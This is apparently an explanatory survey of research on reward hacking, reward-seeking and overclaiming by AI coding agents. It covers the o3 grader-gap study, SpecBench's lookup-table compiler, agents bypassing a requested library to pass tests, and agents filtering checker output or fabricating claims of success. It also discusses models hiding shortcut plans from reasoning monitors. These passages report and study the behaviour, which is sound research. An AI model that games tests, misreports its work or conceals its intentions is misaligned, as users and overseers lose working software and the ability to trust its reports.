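In the date parser example, suppose that passing the one visible test earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0. The model makes ten attempts. In eight, it tries to write a proper parser, and three of these pass. In the other two, it adds a special case for the test's date, and both pass. The average reward is 0.5 overall, 0.375 for the attempts at a proper parser and 1 for the special cases. Training therefore shifts the model towards special cases, even though it rarely used them at first.

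In this example, the special cases had an advantage only because some of the eight honest attempts failed, so difficult tasks create more pressure to cheat than easy ones. Training also had cheating to reward only because some of the ten attempts contained a special case. Hidden tests remove the advantage of memorising one date, unless they accept wrong patches, as the tests in some training environments do.

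Training that rewards cheating doesn't always teach a model to cheat. EleutherAI, a research group, built a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and found it harder than expected to produce cheating through reinforcement learning. Its paper *Investigating reward hacking* suggests that the Qwen 3 models it trained tend not to carry cheating over from one coding problem to another. When the group trained models directly on examples of cheating, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalised the behaviour much more readily than the Qwen 3 models did.

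Such rewards could teach a model a narrow trick, like marking difficult tests to be skipped. They could also teach it a general tendency to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. A narrow trick can fail on other tasks, whereas a reward-seeking model can look for new tricks there. But a reward-seeking model needn't cheat if it predicts that the grader will reward honest work.

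A year before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had seen signs that models don't cheat simply because they misunderstand what users want. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited scoring code while showing that they knew users wouldn't want this. When asked about such strategies, the models rejected them.

### What o3 learned about its grader

A reward-seeking model and a model that tries to do what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a single training run. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so these weren't the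 versions that the public used.

One of the experiments went as follows:

1. Write a large set of fictional documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, which state that the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Write a second set with the two preferences swapped.
2. Train one copy of the model on each set, so that the copies hold opposite beliefs.
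3. Give each copy a coding task that it can complete only with a restricted tool, and require it to promise a supervisor that it won't use the tool.
4. Count how often each copy breaks the promise.

The grader gap is the difference between the two rates. A gap of zero would mean that the model's beliefs about the grader had no effect beyond that of its beliefs about the leadership, and a large positive gap means that the model sided with the grader.

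| Stage of training | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that they taught it to be dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise, even though the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty.

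Højmark and colleagues used training documents because stating a conflict between grader and user in the prompt could spoil the experiment. Some models recognised the stated conflict as a test. One chose the user's preference because it reasoned that the graders would reward that choice. It therefore appeared loyal to the user while showing the behaviour the experiment was meant to detect.

The team also looked at harmless coding-style choices, such as whether to write a Python loop in its long or short form. The average grader gap across 14 of these tests grew during training. When the documents instead set the user against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against a fictional EU regulation, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This makes it unlikely that the later versions had simply become more suggestible.

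The team checked the method on models whose behavior they already knew. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a post about the study, describes three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy sided most strongly with the party it had been trained to please. The grader gap was 86 points in another version of gpt-oss-120b, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat, compared with 33 in the original. A version of Kimi K2.5 trained to cheat changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had internalized the cheating less.

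These results are good evidence that o3 gave more weight to its grader as training went on. They don't show which training tasks caused this tendency, or how much of it would remain after safety training, which the run didn't include. The trend was stronger on some tests than on others.

Some models' written reasoning also shows them considering how they will be graded. In one test, a late version of o3 was asked for a random odd number, but the prompt included a stray block of data indicating that a grader would reward even ones. It reasoned about the grader and answered 4. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted in its favour in 39% to 42%, so in at least some transcripts they favoured the grader without mentioning it.

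### Cheating that spreads and cheating that goes unmentioned

Learning to cheat on code may affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. Faisal reports that models in an August 2026 study by Anthropic learned to cheat during training and went on to more serious misbehaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier experiments with a similar result, in which training on open cheating increased misbehaviour on unrelated prompts. They mention inoculation prompting as a partial remedy. It reduces the conflict between a model's instructions and the behaviour that training rewards, but it can still have undesirable effects.

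Training could instead penalize a model whenever its reasoning shows that it is planning a shortcut, but the model could avoid the penalty by leaving the plan out of its reasoning and still taking the shortcut.

Anyone who read only the reasoning would then think the penalty was working. METR praised OpenAI for not training models this way, because a model trained without that pressure is less likely to hide its intentions.

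### Predictions about further training

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase. They argue that working out what the grader rewards helps in almost any training task, so more reinforcement learning gives a model more chances to discover the strategy and rely on it. They also expect models to get better at recognising when and how they are being graded. The growth they measured in o3 fits this prediction, but it comes from one run of one model.

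Højmark and colleagues argue that a wider range of training tasks wouldn't be enough to remove the tendency, because a competent reward-seeking model may score just as well as one that does what its developers intend. More variety might even strengthen the tendency. In the date parser example, returning 14 March for one input helps with a single task, so it becomes less useful as the tasks become more varied, while a habit of finding out what the checker looks for helps with all of them.

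The prediction that reward-seeking will grow could still be right despite Gray Swan's low rates for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models. Developers may have made these models more honest, but a reward-seeking model that believes graders reward honesty would also do well on Gray Swan's scenarios, just as the late version of o3 mostly kept its promises once it believed the grader rewarded this. METR raised the same concern about the successors to GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating was at least easy to see. METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models showed much less cheating, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

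## Building large programs from a specification

The specification of a whole program describes far more behaviour than anyone can test. If a program has 59 features and one test for each feature alone, the tests cover none of the 1,711 possible pairs of features, or any larger combinations. Bug fixes raise this problem less often because the maintainers have already made the parts of the project work together, whereas an agent that builds a program from scratch has to do that itself.

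### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens in those untested combinations. Its 30 tasks range in size from a parser for the data format JSON, with about 1,500 lines in the reference version, to an operating-system kernel with about 110,000.

The agent gets a written specification, starter code with empty functions, and visible tests that each check one feature. It can run these tests without limit. The hidden tests use the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test might require all three in one query. According to the specification, people will use the features together, so the hidden tests shouldn't require anything new. The reference version of each program passes both sets of tests.

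The measure is a simple difference:

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

Zhao and colleagues call the difference between a program's pass rates on visible and hidden tests the reward hacking gap. A program that passes every visible test and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 40 percentage points.

The study covered about 2,000 runs of Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. An outer program repeatedly prompted the agent to improve the code it had written. Two of the program's three versions used the visible score to choose which attempt to keep or develop further.

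Every model could reach a near-perfect score on the visible tests, so those tests hardly separated the models, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Models that did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, tended to have smaller gaps between the two scores, though none had a gap of zero. Claude Code's gap was roughly 43 to 48 points with all three outer programs. Giving agents more rounds didn't reliably shrink the gaps.

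The abstract reports that the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The main text gives 27 points, and only for the 90th percentile, the level nine runs in ten stay below. The two numbers are probably the same estimate, with one rounded differently or left over from an earlier draft. If so, both describe how bad the worst runs get and are little guide to a typical run. At 27 points per tenfold increase, the gap would be about 50 points larger for the kernel than for the JSON parser. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones.

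### The compiler that stored its answers

One task is to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a machine can run. In one run, Codex compiled the visible test programs with GCC, an established compiler already on the machine, and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" only recognised each test program, looked up the saved output and produced code that printed it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

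Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The outer program selected the table, a fake the agent had also written, as the final product because it scored higher on the visible tests.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. The most common failure was what Zhao and colleagues call feature isolation. In the database task, agents often wrote separate code for joining, grouping and filtering, with no shared record of which columns a query was using. Each feature worked alone, but a query that grouped rows by a column from a joined table failed. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

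### Gaming or failure to fit the parts together

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, which seems to conflict with their own statement that the database was not a deliberate hack. A gap can appear without any gaming. Suppose each feature works in 95% of situations and the failures are independent. A test of one feature passes 95% of the time, and a test that combines four features passes 0.95⁴ = 81% of the time, which gives a gap of 14 points. The measure also has the opposite flaw, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

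Missing feedback explains part of why agents neglect combinations, but many combinations were probably just too hard for these models. Zhao and colleagues showed agents tests of combinations to see whether the gap would close. On the SQL database it fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so the improvement amounts to about three of them. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. The smaller gaps of stronger models also fit the difficulty explanation, because those models have just as much opportunity to game the visible tests.

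A cleaner experiment would give some agents the specification but no tests. If they did just as badly on the hidden tests as the agents that had visible tests, the visible tests couldn't have caused the failures. Reading the code also helps, since an agent would only store a table of answers to game the tests.

### Anthropic's C compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic project in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler in Rust without internet access. Each agent claimed a job by adding a small file to the shared repository, did the work, merged its changes and started again in a fresh session. This went well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to share out. When the agents reached the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the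 kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with Claude's compiler, so that different agents could track down faults in different files.

The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. The resulting compiler had 100,000 lines and could build Linux 6.9 for three processor families, as well as large projects such as SQLite and FFmpeg. It passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, a compiler engineer known for LLVM and Swift, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

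Carlini also lists its defects:

- It doesn't compile every project, so it can't yet replace a real compiler.
- Its output, with every optimisation switched on, is less efficient than GCC's with every optimisation switched off.
- It calls GCC to produce the 16-bit code that Linux needs to start on x86 processors.
- Its own assembler and linker, which turn the output into a finished program, were still buggy.

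Towards the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added automatic checks to stop this but still couldn't fix several of the defects and concluded that the project had nearly reached the model's limits.

Zhao and colleagues ran this compiler on their own tests. It passed 97.8% of the visible ones and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 for agents that worked under one of SpecBench's outer programs. (They describe a compiler of 186,000 lines built under continuous human supervision, while Carlini describes agents working without active human intervention. They may have tested a later version, but that wouldn't explain the disagreement about supervision.)

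Almost all of the gap came from programs that a compiler should reject. Claude's compiler accepted a function call with too many arguments, for example, and a variable defined twice in the same place. On valid programs that combined features, it passed over 97% of the tests. Nobody had developed it against SpecBench's visible tests, so it can't have gamed them. The gap arose because the tests that guided its development checked only whether valid programs ran correctly.

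### A library that nothing used

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) compares agents with and without access to tests, which SpecBench does not do. The Microsoft researchers asked agents to reproduce a React data table in Angular, a rival toolkit for building web pages. The existing table was the specification, so the agents had to match its behaviour. They also had to deliver the new table as a reusable library that other developers could build into their own applications.

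The researchers used 222 tests that operate the table in a browser. Because a library displays nothing by itself, the tests ran on a demonstration application that showed the table. Agents with access to the tests could run them and see the names of any that failed, but could not see their code. Some of these agents were also cautioned to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". For the others, the researchers removed this caution and some other guidance.

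Ma and colleagues ran GitHub's Copilot CLI three times per condition with each of two models. They then checked whether the demonstration used the library for row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation.

| Access to the tests | Claude Opus 4.7: tests passed | Claude: functions bypassing the library | GPT-5.5: tests passed | GPT: functions bypassing the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
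| None | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| With the caution | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Without the caution | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

In the GPT run that passed 161 tests, the agent had access to the tests but never ran them. In seven of the other 11 runs with access, the agent put at least one function directly into the demonstration, where no other application could use it.

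To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled the library's code for a function and reran that function's tests. In one GPT run with a perfect score of 222, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed after they disabled resizing. The same change in a Claude run with the same score caused 12 of the 29 to fail. They found 12 cases in which the library had working code for a function but the demonstration did not use it, and disabling that code never lowered the score. In another eight cases, the library had no working version of the function to disable. One GPT run produced no library, only a single file of 1,758 lines, and passed 221 tests. In its closing message, the agent still reported that the table components were finished.

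Access to the tests therefore improved the table's behaviour, but often left a developer with little or nothing that could be added to another application. In those runs, sorting and selection really did work in the demonstration. Agents without access wrote real libraries, but these lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours.

Ma and colleagues leave open whether the agents knowingly disregarded the request or didn't notice they had done so. One GPT agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests they knew. The agents' closing messages describe complete libraries, which is consistent with either explanation. The study covers a single task, and because the tests ran on a demonstration, agents had a reason to concentrate their work there. But when the same models did the same task without tests to run, they never bypassed the library, so the tests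 evidently changed what the agents built in this study.

### Rebuilding existing programs

Other benchmarks also use a finished program as the specification, which removes most disputes about what the user meant. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with METR, agents must rebuild 25 command-line programs without seeing the source code or using the internet. They can run the original program, read its documentation and use some of the tests. Epoch AI hides 34% of the tests on average and counts a program as solved only if it passes every test.

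Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that the same work would take an engineer without AI two to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which strictly counts as a failure. Another run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 scored 56% overall, the highest at the time, and that every model failed the most complex tasks.

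The same model scored zero on a similar benchmark. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) asks models to rebuild 200 programs, ranging from small utilities to FFmpeg and SQLite, without seeing any of the tests. In the May 2026 results, no model fully rebuilt any of them, and Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests for only 3% of the programs. Part of the difference comes from the choice of programs and the lack of visible tests. Effort probably mattered too, since Opus 4.7's runs cost an average of $3.81 per program and runs were limited to six hours.

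Contamination is possible here too, but memory is unlikely to explain most of the successes. Epoch AI found that agents rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of remembering and failed on others they did remember.

### One request after another

Most software grows through a series of requests. Replit, whose customers build web products this way, tests models on 17 products that take 241 feature requests to complete. An agent then works through 544 test plans in a browser, and a build passes only if it passes every test plan for that product (Catasta, 2026, *ViBench 2.0*).

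The three strongest of nine models passed up to 98% of the plans, but at most 65% of their builds worked completely. A gap like this is expected, because with 32 plans per product and an independent 98% chance of passing each one, only 52% of builds would pass them all. Results are improving quickly. Over three releases of one model family, the share of working builds rose from 3% to 53% on the products that Replit has made public.

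*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines where such projects start to go wrong. It divides each of 73 features from the histories of real projects into two to ten stages. The agent receives the specification for one stage at a time and continues from its own code, without receiving the results of the hidden tests.

Ten agents passed 62.7% of first stages but completed only 28.5% of the features. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of them, passed 83.6% of first stages and completed 49.3% of the features. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 67.1% and 37.0%. On features with five or more stages, the ten agents together succeeded in 1.5% of runs.

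Mistakes from earlier stages caused many of the later failures. Agents passed the tests of a stage's new behaviour 70.2% of the time when the previous stage had succeeded, but only 22.6% of the time when it had failed. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. When the new feature worked, agents broke existing behaviour in only 3.3% of runs. Carlini's agents had more trouble preserving existing behaviour, but their program was far larger.

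These figures don't prove that an agent's own code makes later work harder, because an agent may fail a stage because it is weak or the feature is difficult to build. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the earlier code by running each later task twice, once on code with the developers' earlier changes and once on code with the agent's own. They used 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects.

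Agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own changes, and the gap was 14.0 points when all the earlier tests also had to pass. In two-thirds of cases, the code they started from already failed an earlier test. When it passed all of them and the next task still needed doing, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, though this difference could be due to chance.

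That suggests the main problem was uncorrected mistakes, with little sign that the agents' working code was harder to extend. But each sequence had only three changes, and they were small, with a median of 17 lines in the developers' versions. In one example from *SlopCodeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 extended a program over eight stages, and the program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240. It ended up with two nearly identical blocks of code for each of seven options, where one shared function would have done. A fault in that repeated code would need correcting in every copy, but three small changes are probably too few for such problems to show up as failed tests.

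## Agents that test and repair their own code

Coding agents often correct their own mistakes before the user sees the result. In a self-repair loop, the agent runs its code, reads the errors and revises the code, with no outside check. The loop is good at removing mistakes that make a program crash but much worse at revealing a misunderstood request, because the agent's own tests usually contain the same misunderstanding.

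### From first draft to final report

Suppose a British user asks an agent to make `parse_date` "accept dates like 05/04/2026", meaning 5 April. The agent assumes the American order and takes the date to be 4 May. The loop might then go like this:

1. The agent writes code that reads the month first.
2. It picks the project's existing date tests and adds one of its own, which expects 4 May.
3. It runs the tests, and the program crashes.
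4. It reads the error message, which names a function that the code uses but never imports.
5. It adds the import and runs the tests again.
6. All the tests pass, so it stops.
7. It reports that the parser accepts the new format and that the tests pass.

Python can detect a missing import without any information about what the user wants. An existing project test can reveal a mistake if it covers the affected behaviour. But finding the wrong date order required a correct reading of the request, and the agent had already misread it when it wrote the test.

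Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, found a similar division in 1,794 runs of seven 2025 models on Terminal-Bench. They used another model to assess, from the beginning of a run, whether the agent could still recover. When that model was given only the task's name, it detected 38% of failures caused by the agent's environment but only 3% of failures where the agent had ignored a stated requirement. When it was also given the requirements, it detected 42% and 22%, respectively.

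Agents also correct errors more often when a tool reveals them. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions for problems that developers had complained about. Of those with a visible resolution, agents had corrected 3% without being told. The share was 20% for failed commands and similar errors, which the command line usually exposes at once. Both figures leave out mistakes that agents corrected before anyone complained.

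### A simple model of the loop

Suppose an agent's first attempt is correct 60% of the time. Its own tests catch half of all wrong programs and never reject a correct one. Half of its repairs succeed, and it keeps repairing the program until its tests pass.

Suppose an agent writes 100 programs, of which 60 are correct and 40 are wrong. Its tests catch 20 of the wrong programs and miss the other 20. The agent tries to repair the 20 that the tests caught, and fixes 10. Of the 10 that are still wrong, the tests miss five and catch five, which the agent tries to repair again.

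| Repair rounds | Correct | Wrong but passing | Still failing the agent's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 70 | 25 | 5 |
| 2 | 72.5 | 26.25 | 1.25 |
| Unlimited | 73.3 | 26.7 | 0 |

To get the last row, let x be the chance that a program the tests have caught ends up correct. Half the time the repair works. Otherwise the program is still wrong, and there is a one in two chance that the tests catch it again, which puts it back where it started:

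x = ½ + ½ · ½ · x, so x = ⅔.

The final share of correct programs is therefore 0.6 + 0.2 × ⅔ = 73.3%. More generally, if p is the share of correct first attempts, d the share of wrong programs the tests catch and r the share of repairs that succeed, the final share is

p + (1 − p) · d · r / (1 − (1 − r) · d).

After the repairs, every program passes its own tests, but more than a quarter are wrong. Passing is also slightly weaker evidence of correctness than it was before any repairs, when 75% of the programs that passed were correct. Repair rounds after the second barely help, but better tests would. If the tests caught 90% of wrong programs, 93% of programs would end up correct.

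Now suppose that half of the 40 wrong programs come from misreading the request, and that the tests never catch these. If the tests still catch half of the ordinary mistakes, only 10 programs go to repair and the final share of correct programs falls to 66.7%. Even if the tests caught every ordinary mistake, the share would be only 80%, because the 20 programs that misread the request would all pass at the first attempt.

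The assumption that tests never reject correct code is optimistic. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) ran model-written tests on existing programs and found that many expected the wrong result. An agent that trusts such a test may try to repair code that was already correct. In the model of the repair loop, if the tests independently reject 10% of correct programs, the final share of correct programs is 71%. If they reject 40%, the loop doesn't improve the share. At 50%, the tests are no better than chance, and the loop lowers the share from 60% to 55%.

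### Lessons from 2023

A model that reviews its own work without running anything can make it worse. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to check and revise their answers to maths and common-sense questions. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. When the researchers stopped the reviews as soon as an answer was correct, accuracy rose to 97.5%. The models could sometimes improve a wrong answer, but they couldn't reliably tell which answers were wrong.

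*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) tested whether repairing a failed program worked better than writing a new one. The models were given the full set of tests for short Python problems, so they could always detect a failure. Compared with an equal number of fresh attempts, GPT-4's pass rate was 1.05 times as high when it wrote ten programs and repaired each once, and 0.97 times as high when it wrote two programs and repaired each ten times.

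GPT-4's difficulty in diagnosing errors limited its ability to repair its own programs. When human programmers explained what was wrong, the success rate of its repairs rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. GPT-4's own explanations were plainly inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers.

### What agents gain from running code

Newer models benefit more from error messages than older ones. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven Llama, Qwen and Gemini models up to four repair rounds on two sets of short Python problems. Every model improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on one set and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on the other. This is strong evidence that execution feedback is a main reason agents do better than a single attempt. But the errors came from the benchmark's own grading tests, which an agent normally can't see, so tests an agent writes itself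 would probably help less.

Repair rates again varied with the kind of error. Models repaired about 77% of errors involving undefined names but only about 45% of those in which the program ran and gave the wrong result.

Feedback also matters in longer jobs. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error. Successful and failed runs produced visible error signals about equally often, but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones, counting only signals that appeared while recovery was still possible. In ImpossibleBench, agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks when the tests were hidden.

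In Arimbur's study, the first two repair rounds produced 76% to 95% of the total gain. A constant success rate can also produce this pattern, as in the simple model above, where two rounds produce 94% of the gain. The share of remaining failures repaired in each round is therefore a better measure of whether models get worse at repair. On the larger problem set, that share fell each round for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which repaired 59 of 93 failing programs in the first round, then 13 of 34, four of 21 and one of 17.

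The problems that remain after the first repairs are probably harder, but models also get stuck. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) found that models repaired most of the recoverable problems within two passes, then kept making similar edits in the same places. Giving them more reasoning didn't help. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) found that debugging usually becomes much less effective after the third attempt. Starting again may therefore be better than a fourth repair, as Olausson and colleagues' comparison with fresh attempts also suggests.

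### How good are the agent's own tests?

In *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis tested directly whether an agent's tests share its mistakes. They collected wrong solutions that five models had written to short Python problems. They then had each model write tests, either by continuing the conversation in which it had written the faulty code or by starting afresh with only the task description. Tests from the continued conversation detected about 14% of the faults, while tests from the description alone detected about 25%.

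The tests written after the code probably missed faults because their expected results matched the code's faulty output, as in the test that expects 4 May. Skipped code doesn't explain the misses, since the tests ran 95% to 99% of the lines. Showing the model the task description again hardly helped once it had seen the code.

At a catch rate of 14%, the simple model ends with 63% of programs correct instead of 73%. At 25%, it ends with 66%. Real catch rates are probably higher, because Konstantinou and colleagues used mostly small models, left out programs that crashed, and chose the hardest fault to detect for each problem. But *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that model-written tests caught at most about 30% of faults, even when the models received a specification and inputs that triggered the faults.

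These catch rates make it less surprising that writing more tests hardly affects how many tasks an agent solves. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 resolved 71.8% of tasks and wrote new test files in 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking resolved 63.4% and wrote them in 97.6%.

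Comparing different models says little about the tests themselves, so the researchers also changed the instructions. They encouraged two models to write test files and told two others not to:

| Model | New instruction | Tasks resolved before | Tasks resolved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
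| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in resolved tasks is statistically significant. The tests may still have helped a little, since both models that stopped writing them resolved fewer tasks, and the confidence interval for Kimi runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2. Leaving out the tests cut Kimi's input by nearly half.

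Agents without new test files could still run the project's tests and try out code from the command line, so this experiment doesn't show that running code is useless. Many of the files that Chen and colleagues counted as tests were closer to exploration than to testing. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 statements that printed a value and five that checked one. Printing a value can help an agent understand the code, but someone still has to judge whether the value is right.

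Tests may help more when they reproduce the reported bug. Such a test should fail on the original code in the way the user described, so it partly checks whether the agent understood the report. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) describes an agent that uses these tests to diagnose the problem as the program runs. It resolved 59.4% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks on average, compared with 50.5% for mini-SWE-agent with the same models. On SWE-bench Verified, it gained only 2.0 points. The agent's diagnostic method may explain some of the improvement.

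### When repair makes no progress

In the failed agent runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated, the decisive mistake typically came at step 7, but the first visible sign of failure didn't appear until around step 16. One GPT-5 agent tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, so the agent built an entire website in the wrong place. It detected the mistake at step 23, when a git command failed because the folder wasn't a repository.

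Zhao and colleagues also recorded what agents mostly did once a run was beyond recovery, in the sense that the agent never got back on track:

| Main behaviour | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that couldn't change the outcome | 28% | 15% |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% |
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% |
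| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% |

In total, fabricated success appeared in 26% of failed runs, often alongside one of the other behaviours. It usually began only once recovery had become impossible. These models passed 19% to 45% of the tasks, depending on the harness, so current models would probably reach that point less often.

Agents can repeat a failing step many times. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) describes an agent that tried to edit one file 183 times, failed every time and stopped only when it reached its spending limit. *Wink* (2026), which examined runs that users had marked as bad, treats three or more similar tool calls in a row as a warning sign.

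Further repairs can also destroy a good solution. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) found that in 22.6% of SWE-agent's failures on SWE-bench Verified, the agent had reached the correct code and then abandoned or broken its progress. In five cases, it had written a patch identical to the maintainers' fix before spoiling it. If the agent's own tests had shown that the patch was correct, it could have stopped there.

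Agents sometimes filter out the output they need to find errors in their code. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which an agent ran the code checker Biome but kept only the lines containing "Checked". The remaining line showed how many files Biome had checked and that it had applied no fixes. Biome can print the same line when it finds errors, but the agent reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error.

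### Reports that claim too much

Yang and colleagues checked 435 final or interim reports from real sessions against records of what the agents had done. They found that 162 of the reports (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. This rate is far above the 2% of sessions in which Transluce found severe overselling, largely because Yang and colleagues counted even minor unsupported claims.

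They also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after doing real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request that the user wanted updated hadn't changed. Another tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with and assured the user that the real program would start normally, but the program still hung.

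Correcting such a claim took a median of three more messages from the user and about five and a half minutes of recorded work by the agent.

Claims about tests that never ran seem to be rarer. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compared agents' final messages with their command logs. It counted runs in which the agent claimed passing tests without running any, concealed a destructive command or said almost nothing after editing files. Gemini CLI did one of these in five of 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most of the other setups never did. The count combines all three behaviours, so the rate for unrun tests alone can't be higher.

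An agent can also change its code again after running its tests. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where agents had to build and improve other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. In the study's building and improvement tasks, agents' admissions of partial completion or failure were more reliable than their claims of completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 admissions, and all nine unsupported reports claimed completion.

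Checking an agent's report is harder still when the task is a review, since there may be no program to run. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of review runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. By contrast, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, confirmed only 13 overclaims in an experiment with at least 504 steps of work. In one of the 13, the agent's message mentioned that its own tests were failing.

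It isn't clear whether agents' reports are becoming more accurate. Tang and colleagues found inaccurate reports in 22.6% of the problems that developers complained about, and this share rose between February 2025 and April 2026. But the number of problems per user message fell over the same period, so inaccurate reports may not have become more common.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, which describes the model's testing, gives more encouraging figures. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), the card reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. The card also covers 886 sessions in which Anthropic used the closely related Mythos 5 internally. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) reports that the recurring failures in those sessions included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort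 and presenting guesses as facts.

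## Variation between runs and unrequested damage

A coding agent that receives the same request twice may write a correct patch the first time and a wrong one the second. The model generates its words partly at random, and one different word early in a run can lead the agent to a different file and a different fix. The resolve rate averages over these differences, so a user can't tell from it how far to rely on the agent for a particular task. It also counts all failures equally, whether the agent left a bug unfixed or deleted the user's data.

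### Two agents with the same score

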